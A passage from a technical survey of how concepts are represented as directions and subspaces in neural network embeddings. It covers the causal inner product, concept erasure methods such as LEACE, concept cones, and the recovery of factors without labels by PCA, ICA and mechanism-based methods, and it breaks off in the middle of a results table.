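Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, ask how we should measure angles so that independent concepts are orthogonal, rather than how to change the directions to make them orthogonal.

A language model turns the text so far into a context vector λ and has a vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ). If we apply any invertible linear map to the word vectors, a matching map on the context vectors keeps all the probabilities the same. Such a map can change the angle between two word vectors, but training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary angle.

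Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a causal inner product, which makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, since a word can't undergo both changes.

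To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated among words drawn at random from the vocabulary. French text might be mostly about men, and a probe trained on it could learn this, but the vocabulary contains words for both sexes in both languages. The assumption leads to a family of inner products, with one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

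⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the word vectors. In the room example with uncorrelated factors of unit variance, d₁ᵀΣ⁻¹d₂ is 0, although the ordinary cosine is 0.6, so the effect directions are orthogonal under this product without having been moved. Multiplying d₁ by Σ⁻¹ also gives the perfect readout w₁, so this geometry links effect directions to readout directions. Turning each direction by 18 degrees to make the pair orthogonal would have made both kinds inaccurate. In a language model, the same multiplication converts a direction between words into a vector for steering the context.

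They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2, using word pairs for 27 concepts. The differences within pairs lined up better than those between random words for every concept except thing-to-part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, though related ones, such as the verb forms, still overlapped. Adding the male-to-female vector to contexts like "Long live the" made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making the capitalised "King" more likely relative to "king".

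The method works only for concepts with two values, each of which a single word can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such word pairs, and that one pair can illustrate several concepts at once.

A more serious objection, from Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, is that the orthogonality also appears where it shouldn't. They mainly criticize *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park et al. that predicts right angles between the vectors for categories and their subcategories and tests the prediction on more than 900 concepts. Golechha and colleagues found similar right angles for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. They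 also found them for categories made of unrelated words, and even for random word vectors that no model had learned.

Much of the orthogonality between concept directions comes from the number of dimensions. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.02. Whitening also pushes word vectors apart. If there were as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors orthogonal, and then even invented categories would be orthogonal if they had no words in common.

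The near-zero products between unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a meaningful geometry. The remaining overlaps between related concepts are stronger evidence, and so is the steering result, because a random direction would be very unlikely to turn "king" into "queen". Yao and colleagues note that the dispute is about which inner product justifies the claim of orthogonality.

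Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether this geometry helps carry concept directions from one language to another. They whitened the vectors of both languages before aligning them, then repeated the procedure with fake covariance matrices that had the same variances as the real ones but in random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real matrices beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the fake ones did so in 51.0%. The specific directions in the covariance matrix therefore gave no measurable benefit for this task, though the test doesn't address whether separable concepts are orthogonal within one language. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still applies the product to measure how concepts interact across languages, on the grounds that correlations in the data can distort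 ordinary angles.

### When the constraint helps

You can't tell from the cosine between two estimated directions whether to make them orthogonal. The table compares four cases in which the directions are estimated from group means. Co-occurrence is how much more often each concept appears with the other than without it. Cross-talk is how much a projection onto one concept's direction picks up the other concept, relative to its own.

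| Cosine of true effect directions | Co-occurrence | Cosine of estimates | Cross-talk before | Cross-talk after making them orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.33 |

In the first row, all of the overlap comes from the data, and orthogonality removes exactly the error. This works only because both concepts have the same bias. With the unequal biases of the "beard" and "man" example, about 0.09 of cross-talk would remain. The second and fourth rows both have an estimated cosine of 0.6, but the orthogonality constraint reduces cross-talk in one and creates it in the other. With complete, accurate labels and no noise, joint regression followed by the inverse matrix gives zero cross-talk in every row.

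A researcher with good labels should therefore run the joint regression first. If the overlap mostly disappears, an orthogonality penalty will do little harm and may make the estimates more stable. If a large overlap remains and the list of concepts is reasonably complete, the encoder probably represents the concepts along overlapping directions, and the inverse matrix is the right tool for reading them.

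The orthogonality constraint is most useful when labels are too few or too strongly correlated for joint regression to work. It then replaces missing data with an assumption, so its value depends on how plausible that assumption is for the concepts in question. Two results give it some general support. Uselis and colleagues prove that certain kinds of generalisation to unseen combinations require orthogonal concept directions, and Zhou and Gerych found that making their jointly estimated directions exactly orthogonal improved retrieval. But orthogonality is a poor assumption for concepts that imply or exclude each other, such as "goatee" and "no beard", however large the dataset is.

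## Does one direction hold everything the embedding says about a concept?

Joint regression and orthogonality penalties can both improve a concept's direction, but they still give each concept only one, and some concepts need more. Profession has many values, and there is no reason to expect nurses, lawyers and poets to lie along one line. Days of the week repeat, so a line from Monday to Sunday puts two neighbouring days at opposite ends. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days as a circle in two dimensions. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines this interpretation in another model.

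A network can also store a concept redundantly. If the first two entries of an embedding both equal wall colour, a probe can read the colour perfectly from the first entry alone. Deleting that entry doesn't remove the colour, because the second entry still contains it.

### Subspaces and how to score them

A concept subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions. Two directions span a plane, which is enough to contain a circle. For a concept with 28 values, the differences between the average embeddings for each value span at most 27 dimensions.

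Any set of directions defines a subspace, so researchers need a way to tell good subspaces from bad ones. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) train linear probes for the concept and for a second concept, both on the part of the embedding inside the subspace and on what remains after removing that part. In one test case, they use BERT, a language model, to turn short biographies into embeddings. Each biography is labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The table defines their four measures and gives the limits for a gender subspace, with profession as the second concept.

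| Measure | Definition | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | accuracy for gender inside the subspace | 99.1%, as with the whole embedding | 53.5%, from always guessing the commoner gender |
| Leakage | accuracy for gender after removing the subspace | 53.5% | 99.1% |
| Purity | error for profession inside the subspace | 70.0%, from always guessing the commonest profession | 25.3%, as with the whole embedding |
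| Interference | error for profession after removing the subspace | 25.3% | 70.0% |

A subspace contains a concept if retention is high and leakage is low. Probing studies usually report only something like retention, which can't reveal a second copy of the concept elsewhere in the embedding. Researchers can check for a second copy by removing the subspace and trying to predict the concept again.

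### Why removing a probe's direction is not enough

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed an early method for erasing a concept, called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Remove the direction of its weights from every embedding by an orthogonal projection, so that the classifier gives the same output for all of them.
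3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

They tested it on GloVe word vectors, using words with male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. For BERT embeddings of biographies, they used 300 classifiers. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

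However, the number of rounds does not reliably indicate the number of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the two class averages, protected against linear classifiers about as well as multiple rounds did and changed the rest of the space less.

The difference between readout and effect directions explains why. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, the class averages differ by (3, 0), while the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Removing the direction (1, 2) leaves a difference of (2.4, −1.2) between the averages, 89% as long as the original. If the classes are equally common, the best accuracy falls from about 99% to 90%. If (1, 0) is removed instead, the averages become equal and accuracy drops to 50% in one step. Iterative nullspace projection removes readout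 directions, so it may need many rounds to erase a concept that has a single effect direction.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) turns this into a general method, least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average embedding. A linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on that class's average embedding, so if the average embeddings are equal, the average outputs are too. With a convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss, variation in the output within a class can't improve the predictions.

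Many linear maps make the class averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the mean squared change. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average embedding μ and whiten the result with the matrix W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings.
2. Compute the covariance between the whitened embedding and the label for each class. This gives one vector per class, and together these vectors span the directions to remove.
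3. Project the whitened embedding orthogonally onto that span, using a projection matrix P.
4. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from the original embedding.

As a formula, this is

r(e) = e − W⁻¹PW(e − μ).

The projection is orthogonal in the whitened space but usually oblique in the original one. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE measures the concept with the best linear readout, then subtracts the difference between the class averages, scaled by that measurement. In the room example with uncorrelated factors, erasing wall colour leaves e − (w₁ · e)d₁ = z₂d₂, which is the contribution of size.

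In a small example from the paper, LEACE's oblique projection changes the embeddings less than an orthogonal projection does. The four embeddings are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), and only the first and third have the concept. The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the orthogonal projection makes them equal by setting the second entry to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second entry with a copy of the first. The first entry is unrelated to the concept, so this also makes the averages equal, and it predicts part of the second entry, so the mean squared change is only 1.

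The gain is large in trained networks. LEACE erased part of speech, which has 18 possible values, from BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the concept partly predictable. *LEACE* also reports that erasing part of speech at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method, while removing random directions had no effect. Anyone using only the orthogonal method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

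### What the guarantee covers

LEACE guarantees that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss on the data used to fit LEACE than the best constant guess.

The guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose one coordinate has the values −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four images with the concept and 0 for four images without it. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies seven of the eight images correctly. A probe trained in the usual way, with a convex loss, would not find this threshold, because its best output is a constant.

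The guarantee also doesn't extend to new data or nonlinear predictors. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased CelebA attributes from the embeddings of four image encoders. On the fitting data, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On pictures of people not in that data, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. The linear probes scored above 0.5 on new people because of estimation error. He, Li and colleagues show that the squared gap between class averages on new data, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to the number of embedding dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples.

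Finally, the guarantee applies to the whole dataset, not to groups within it. If wall colour (z₁) and size (z₂) have mean zero, unit variance and a correlation of 0.6, erasing wall colour from the room embedding leaves (z₂ − 0.6z₁)d₂. This is uncorrelated with wall colour over all scenes, but among scenes with objects of the same size, it determines wall colour exactly. Erasure also lowers the correlation between size and the coefficient of d₂ from 1 to 0.8.

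He and colleagues prove that no eraser can avoid this conflict. If two yes-or-no concepts are correlated and the embedding keeps a linear signal of one, the other must remain linearly readable, either overall or within groups that share the same value of the first. They tested the effect of erasure on chest X-rays by erasing the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A linear probe that also received the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.606. A variant that erases only the tube-related differences within each diagnosis kept the AUROC for collapsed lungs at 0.865, and tubes remained about as detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

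### Five ways to find a subspace

Naowarat and colleagues compared five methods against a random subspace as a baseline. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) use probe weights. Two others use the principal components of the class averages and the covariances between embeddings and labels. The fifth is LEACE.

Besides gender and profession in BERT, they studied 39 speech sounds, or phones, and speaker identity in HuBERT, a model trained on unlabelled speech. They found each subspace on one part of the data, trained the probes on another and scored them on a third. For speech, they found the subspaces with 40 speakers and ran the probes on 40 others. Earlier studies often used the same data to find a subspace and train the probes, in which case LEACE has no leakage by construction.

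Each cell of the table gives retention and then leakage, in percent.

| Subspace | Gender | Profession | Phones | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 99.1, 53.5 | 74.7, 30.0 | 87.8, 7.8 | 79.9, 2.7 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3, 98.7 | 77.7, 63.8 | 87.0, 85.6 | 47.3, 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3, 99.0 | 76.0, 63.0 | 82.5, 86.0 | 48.8, 63.6 |
| Class averages | 99.2, 58.2 | 72.2, 29.8 | 76.6, 29.6 | 18.1, 54.3 |
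| Covariances | 99.1, 58.6 | 72.0, 30.0 | 76.6, 29.6 | 18.0, 54.4 |
| LEACE | 99.3, 58.6 | 76.0, 30.0 | 82.6, 29.6 | 48.9, 54.4 |
| Random | 60.3, 99.1 | 53.4, 74.3 | 57.9, 87.6 | 7.5, 77.4 |

(Some retention scores slightly exceed the "best possible" because a probe with fewer inputs can generalise better.)

LEACE combines the strengths of LDA and the covariance method. It has almost the same retention as LDA because it reads the concept with the same directions, and the same leakage as the covariance method because it removes the same directions. The subspaces made of probe weights leak heavily because, as the two-channel example showed, removing a readout direction leaves most of the difference between the class averages in place.

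Even after LEACE erases a concept, some information about it leaks on unseen data. Phones could still be predicted with 29.6% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for guessing. When Naowarat and colleagues used a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, gender leakage rose from 58.6% to 68.5%.

Speaker identity was the clearest failure. A probe on the LEACE subspace identified 48.9% of the new speakers correctly, and a probe on everything outside it identified 54.4%. When the subspace and the probes were fitted on the same speakers, the outside probe's accuracy fell to 2.7%, the level of guessing. The method had therefore found how those 40 voices differ, but not all the ways other voices differ.

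More speakers helped up to a point. With 1,172 speakers and a 40-dimensional subspace, retention was 60.9% and leakage 39.7%. Expanding the subspace to 500 of the embedding's 768 dimensions raised retention to 77.4% and cut leakage to 6.9%. But the larger subspace also contained much more information about phones. A probe predicted them from it with an error of 30.2%, compared with 89.0% at 40 dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues expect similar trouble with other concepts with an open-ended list of values, such as the identity of a face.

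Poor containment doesn't imply that a concept is mixed with others. Removing the original 40-dimensional speaker subspace raised the error for phones only from 12.2% to 12.5%. Conversely, LEACE contained profession well, but removing profession raised the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Naowarat and colleagues take this as a sign that the two subspaces overlap. But correlation alone could produce the same effect, as the room example with correlated factors shows, and some professions in the biographies are mostly male or mostly female.

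The results also depend on which concept one starts from. Removing gender barely affected profession, and no probe could read profession from the gender subspace. This high purity is weak evidence that the two concepts are separate, because a single number could hardly distinguish 28 professions anyway.

### Different subspaces can predict a concept equally well

In BERT, the one-dimensional LDA subspace predicts gender with 99.3% accuracy, and the rest of the embedding predicts it with 99.0%. In the version of BERT trained on professions, a random subspace with as many dimensions as there are professions predicts profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as the whole embedding.

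So there may be no unique direction that predicts a concept. Naowarat and colleagues point out that this undermines studies that find a subspace by its predictive accuracy and then interpret its geometry. Another subspace may predict the concept just as well but form quite different angles with the subspaces for other concepts.

The embedding they describe as redundant may still store the concept only once. In the two-channel example, only one channel carries the signal, yet the perpendicular directions (1, 2) and (2, −1) both predict the class well. With hundreds of dimensions and little noise, a concept with one effect direction can have many good readouts.

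The difference between class averages, by contrast, is unique for a given dataset, and every linear eraser has to remove it. This makes it a better candidate for "the" direction of a yes-or-no concept, although it still depends on which concepts occur together in the data.

### A cone for each concept

Erasure removes everything in a concept's subspace, but some applications need the variation inside it. Suppose someone wants to search for pictures with a similar animal, ignoring the rest of the scene. If "animal" had only one direction, the animal part of every picture would point the same way, and searching with a picture of a dog would give the same ranking as searching with a picture of a horse.

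Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, give each concept several directions, usually 5 to 20. They write an embedding as a sum of one component per concept present in the image, and each component is a weighted sum of that concept's directions. They don't allow negative weights, because the opposite of a vector may represent something quite different. A concept's possible components therefore form a cone.

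They learn the directions from images labelled with general concepts. One version alternates between fitting the weights and updating the directions. The other is an autoencoder that sets the weights of absent concepts to zero during training.

To test the cones, they took a picture, kept only the component of its embedding for one concept, and ranked other pictures by their similarity to that component. The table gives the mean average precision of the first 20 results on MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs, using embeddings from a large CLIP encoder. The finer labels, such as "dog" within "animal", were not used in training.

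| Search with | General label | Finer label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 0.794 | 0.694 |
| Several directions per concept, fitted to each concept separately | 0.849 | 0.294 |
| SLiCC | 0.950 | 0.785 |
| SLiCC, with all the concepts in the picture separated jointly | 0.938 | 0.739 |
| SLiCC autoencoder | 0.975 | 0.810 |
| SLiCC autoencoder, negative weights allowed | 0.936 | 0.664 |

Fitting the concepts together and forbidding negative weights both matter a great deal for the finer labels. But better retrieval doesn't necessarily mean better isolation. The standard SLiCC search projects the whole embedding onto one cone, so the component can include traces of other concepts. Separating all the concepts jointly should remove more of those traces, yet it lowered both scores.

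Li and colleagues suggest that information shared between concepts helps to find similar pictures. Their results on artificial images support this. They pasted two or three randomly chosen pictures into one image, so that an object's surroundings gave little information about it. On these images, joint separation raised the score for finer labels from 0.658 to 0.721. In ordinary photographs, a sofa or a field helps to predict which animal is present, so a concept's component can score higher on retrieval if it contains information about other concepts, which it is supposed to exclude.

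## When can directions be recovered without labels?

Labeling takes time and money, and someone has to choose in advance which concepts to label. A method that used only the embeddings would avoid both problems and might find concepts nobody had thought of. But many sets of directions fit the same embeddings equally well, so such a method needs an extra assumption to exclude the wrong ones.

### Why the embeddings do not determine the axes

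Suppose that wall colour z₁ and object size z₂ are independent, and that each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a scene is then proportional to

exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance between (z₁, z₂) and the origin. A plot of many scenes is a round cloud with no preferred axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two mixtures,

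u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which are also independent and normal with variance 1. No statistic of the cloud can reveal whether the scenes came from settings for colour and size or from settings for u₁ and u₂.

The room embedding, with effect directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), has the same ambiguity. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that embeddings of such factors follow a normal distribution with covariance DDᵀ, so any other matrix with the same product fits equally well. The directions (1.13, 0.57) and (−0.28, 0.57), which are the effects of u₁ and u₂, give the same variances of 1.36 and 0.64 and the same covariance of 0.48. More embeddings would make the estimates of these three numbers more precise, but three numbers cannot determine the four entries of D. With six factors, D has 36 entries and the covariance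 matrix has only 21 distinct ones, which leaves 15 degrees of freedom undetermined.

If factors can affect images in nonlinear ways, the problem extends to independent factors with any continuous distribution. Three steps turn them into different factors with the same distribution:

1. Convert each factor to its percentile, and the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
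2. Rotate the results by 45 degrees.
3. Convert each one back to a percentile, and then to the scale of the original factor.

If both factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scene (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.18), while (0.5, 0.5) is unchanged. The two scenes differ only in the first factor but in both new coordinates. A program that took the new coordinates and reversed these steps before drawing would produce exactly the same collection of images.

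Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many alternatives that produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result in 1999. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that changing one of the original factors changes every coordinate of the alternative. A representation that separates one set of factors must therefore mix the other. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the original set could not be identified even with unlimited data.

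The theorem covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* suggests that a similar result holds for dependent ones. It also places no restrictions on how images are generated, while real scenes have structure that may favour the right solution. Assuming e = Dz when analysing a trained encoder excludes the nonlinear alternatives, but if the factors are normally distributed, it still leaves rotations of them as possible solutions.

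Squires and Ravikumar give a general way to check whether a set of assumptions is enough to guarantee recovery. It is enough if the only remixings of the factors that keep both the factors' distribution and the encoding within their assumed classes are harmless ones, such as reordering. With standard normal factors and an arbitrary D, every rotation keeps both within their classes. A researcher can exclude the rotations by assuming more about the factors or about how they affect the images.

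### Assumptions about the factors

Leemann and colleagues were the first to work out such guarantees for directions in an already trained encoder. They began with two classical methods.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that give uncorrelated coordinates. These are the effect directions if the factors are uncorrelated, their variances differ, and the encoder represents them along perpendicular directions of equal length. Suppose the effect directions are (0.71, 0.71) for wall colour and (−0.71, 0.71) for size, and wall colour has variance 4 while size has variance 1. The cloud of embeddings is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, and its long axis is the direction for wall colour. If the variances were equal, the cloud would be a circle and PCA could not recover the two directions.

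PCA also fails when effect directions overlap. In the room embedding with independent factors of variance 1, the first principal direction is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between d₁ and d₂. The two PCA coordinates are proportional to z₁ + z₂ and z₂ − z₁, so each mixes the factors equally. Leemann and colleagues consider an orthogonal encoding unlikely in practice.

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows any effect directions as long as D has full rank, but it requires the factors to be fully independent, with at most one normally distributed. Comon proved in 1994 that, under these conditions, coordinates are independent only if they are the original factors, up to order and scale.

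An example with two independent factors shows why this works. Each factor is −1 or 1 with equal probability. After whitening, the embeddings sit at the corners of a square, and the only unknown is the rotation that aligns the axes with the factors. Along the true axes, each coordinate is −1 or 1, and knowing one gives no information about the other. If the axes are off by 45 degrees, each coordinate is −1.41, 0 or 1.41. The coordinates are still uncorrelated, but whenever one is non-zero the other is 0, so they are not independent.

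ICA algorithms often search for the directions along which the data look least normal, because a mixture of independent quantities tends to look more normal than its parts. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of non-normality, is 0 for a normal distribution, −2 for the original factors in the example, and −1 for their 45-degree mixtures. Two normal factors would give 0 in every direction.

ICA assumes that the factors are independent. If they are correlated, no rotation can separate them after whitening. Many image generators and autoencoders also use a roughly normal embedding space, which may remove the non-normality that ICA relies on.

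### Assumptions about the pixels

Leemann and colleagues therefore looked for a signal other than the factors' distribution. In many images, different factors change different pixels. For example, a bird's wing colour affects the pixels showing its wings, and its beak length affects those around its beak.

Let g be the process that turns factors into an image. Its Jacobian, J_g, is a table of derivatives with one row per pixel and one column per factor. Each column shows how much every pixel changes when one factor changes slightly. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that, in any one scene, at most one factor affects each pixel. The pixels that a factor affects can differ from scene to scene, so objects may move.

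The process g is unknown, but anyone with the encoder f can compute its Jacobian, J_f. Each row of J_f, which we call a pixel map, shows how strongly one coordinate responds to each pixel. Multiplying J_f by a candidate matrix M gives the pixel maps of the recovered coordinates, and DMA chooses M so that these maps do not overlap.

Take an image of four pixels. Two show the wall and have brightness z₁. The other two lie where the object meets the floor and have brightness z₂. An encoder that averages each pair and then mixes the averages with the room matrix D has the pixel maps

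(0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4).

The readout direction w₁ = (1, −0.75) subtracts 0.75 times the second map from the first, leaving (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is nonzero only at the wall pixels. The readout for size gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Any other mixture would respond to both kinds of pixels.

Leemann and colleagues turn this criterion into a loss. Let A be the matrix MJ_f(x) after taking absolute values and scaling each row to length 1. They minimise

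L(M) = E‖AAᵀ − I‖²,

where E is the average over images and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The off-diagonal entries of AAᵀ measure the overlap between pixel maps. In the example, the overlap is 0.51 before the correction, for a loss of 0.53, and both are 0 afterwards. The absolute values stop positive and negative overlaps from cancelling. Only M changes during the optimisation, so the encoder stays as it was.

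The guarantee also requires a "faithful encoder", which represents the factors linearly, so that e = Dz, and ignores pixel changes that no factor could cause. Leemann and colleagues call the second property laziness. In the four-pixel image, the two object pixels always have the same brightness, so an encoder could add their difference to its estimate of wall colour without changing the estimate for any real image. But the pixel map for wall colour would then include the object pixels, and the correct M would no longer give disjoint maps.

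Trained networks meet this requirement only roughly. Adversarial examples, in which tiny pixel changes alter a classifier's output, show that networks can respond to changes that correspond to nothing in the scene. A classifier may also discard factors that its task doesn't need, so no direction can recover them.

When all the assumptions hold, DMA needs only the gradients at one image, and no statistics. The calculation selects as many linearly independent columns of J_f as there are factors and inverts the resulting square matrix. In the example, the columns for pixels 1 and 3 give twice the inverse of D, which contains the right readout directions. Correlations between factors do not affect this calculation.

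Requiring that no two factors change the same pixel is strict. The colour and the width of a bar, for example, both affect the pixels at its edges. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA), which Leemann and colleagues adapted from work by Gresele and colleagues on generators, requires only that the columns of J_g be orthogonal. Two factors may then change the same pixels, as long as the products of their effects on each pixel sum to zero. IMA uses the same loss as the disjoint case, but without the absolute values.

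Orthogonality in one scene is not enough to identify the factors, however. Suppose that the pixel maps of two factors are orthogonal and both have a squared length of 1. Their 45-degree mixtures are then orthogonal too. If the squared lengths are 1 and 4 in another scene, the mixtures have a dot product of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in that scene, so only the true factors have orthogonal maps in both scenes. If both squared lengths rise to 4 instead, the mixtures stay orthogonal and still can't be distinguished from the true factors. IMA therefore requires that the strengths of the factors' pixel effects change by different ratios between at least two scenes. PCA requires unequal variances for the same reason, and the proofs use the same lemma.

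Leemann and colleagues illustrate a failure of this condition with a sky divided into a "left sky" and a "right sky" that always affect pixels equally strongly. The sky's overall brightness and the difference between its halves also have orthogonal effects on pixels, so IMA cannot distinguish this pair of concepts from the left and right skies. DMA can, because overall brightness and the difference affect the same pixels.

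| Method | Factors | Encoding and images | Criterion for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | uncorrelated, with unequal variances | orthogonal effect directions of equal length | perpendicular directions, uncorrelated coordinates |
| ICA | independent, at most one normal | any D of full rank | independent coordinates |
| DMA | any distribution | faithful encoder, factors change different pixels | pixel maps do not overlap |
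| IMA | any distribution | faithful encoder, orthogonal pixel effects, unequal magnitude ratios | pixel maps are orthogonal |

### Bars and coloured rooms

Leemann and colleagues first tested DMA and IMA on two artificial datasets. FourBars has three bars that change from black to white and a fourth that moves up and down. Each factor changes its own pixels, but the relative strengths of these effects stay constant. ColorBar has a single bar that varies in colour, width and vertical position, so the factors share pixels but have orthogonal effects. Leemann and colleagues computed the encoders instead of training them, so that the remaining assumptions would hold exactly.

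The results matched the theorems. On FourBars, the DCI disentanglement score, which is 1 for perfect separation, was 1.00 for DMA and 0.24 for IMA. On ColorBar, it was 0.26 for DMA and 1.00 for IMA. Each method therefore fails badly when its condition does not hold, even with perfect gradients.

In the next experiment, Leemann and colleagues resampled Shapes3D to give two factors a moderate correlation (s = 0.4) and trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on the images. They then fitted each recovery method to the embeddings and computed the scores on uncorrelated images, so that the correlation would not distort them. The table gives DCI scores for correlated floor and wall colours, averaged over five runs.

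| Autoencoder | Original coordinates | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DipVAE | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

They repeated this with two other pairs of correlated factors, for 12 cases in all. DMA scored highest in 11 of them, with gains of 2% to 29% over the original coordinates. In the remaining case, a FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, DMA lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.556. Some of the gains are too small to count as evidence. For instance, an increase from 0.502 to 0.510 is well within the standard error of 0.05.

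PCA made the coordinates worse in every case. Autoencoders of this type are trained to have separate coordinates, so their original axes are already a reasonable guess, and axes chosen by variance are usually worse.

Even the best scores are far below 1, partly because the DCI score covers all six factors. When Leemann and colleagues scored only floor and wall colour, DMA raised the BetaVAE's score from 0.579 to 0.868. They attribute much of the remaining gap to factors the autoencoders encode nonlinearly. In a BetaTCVAE they examined closely, no method separated shape from size.

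The measured benefit also depends on the score used. For the BetaVAE in the table, DMA nearly doubled the mutual information gap, from 0.309 to 0.594, but lowered the FactorVAE score from 0.834 to 0.813. The FactorVAE score often doesn't reflect improvements of this kind.

DMA helped most at the moderate correlation in the main experiment. For floor and wall colour, its average gain across the four autoencoders was 0.08 at s = 0.4 and 0.04 at the stronger correlation, s = 0.2. Without correlation, it lowered the score by an average of 0.04, mostly because of one very poor result with FactorVAE. Researchers who don't know how strongly the factors are correlated therefore can't assume DMA will help.

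Leemann and colleagues also drew the factors from a normal distribution, where ICA has no guarantee, and varied the correlation between floor and wall colour. The BetaVAE's own coordinates got worse once the correlation passed 0.5. DMA and IMA scored about 0.145 higher on average up to a correlation of 0.85. Beyond that, the advantage disappeared, possibly because the autoencoder had merged the two colours. DMA and IMA also still scored higher when more pairs of factors were correlated, up to all 15.

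Results on MPI3D, which contains photographs of a robot arm, were much weaker. DMA improved on the original coordinates in only five of 12 cases, and its scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.33. The autoencoders could not reconstruct the arm and the object clearly, so their embeddings probably lacked much of the information that DMA was supposed to separate.

IMA should apply to more kinds of image than DMA, yet DMA did better in 11 of the 12 Shapes3D cases. Noise in the gradients may explain part of this. On a version of FourBars that meets the conditions for both methods, both scored above 0.9 with exact gradients. When Leemann and colleagues added noise to the gradients, IMA's score fell slightly more than DMA's at every noise level. DMA is slower than PCA and ICA, taking about 19 minutes compared with five, but it kept most of its benefit when limited to the same running time.

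### A classifier and photographs of birds

Unlike an autoencoder, a classifier doesn't have to retain most of an image's content. To test DMA on a classifier, Leemann and colleagues trained a small network to sort Shapes3D images into eight classes defined by four two-valued concepts, such as cylinder or cube. Then they correlated two of the colours. Smaller values of s again mean stronger correlation.

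| Method | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
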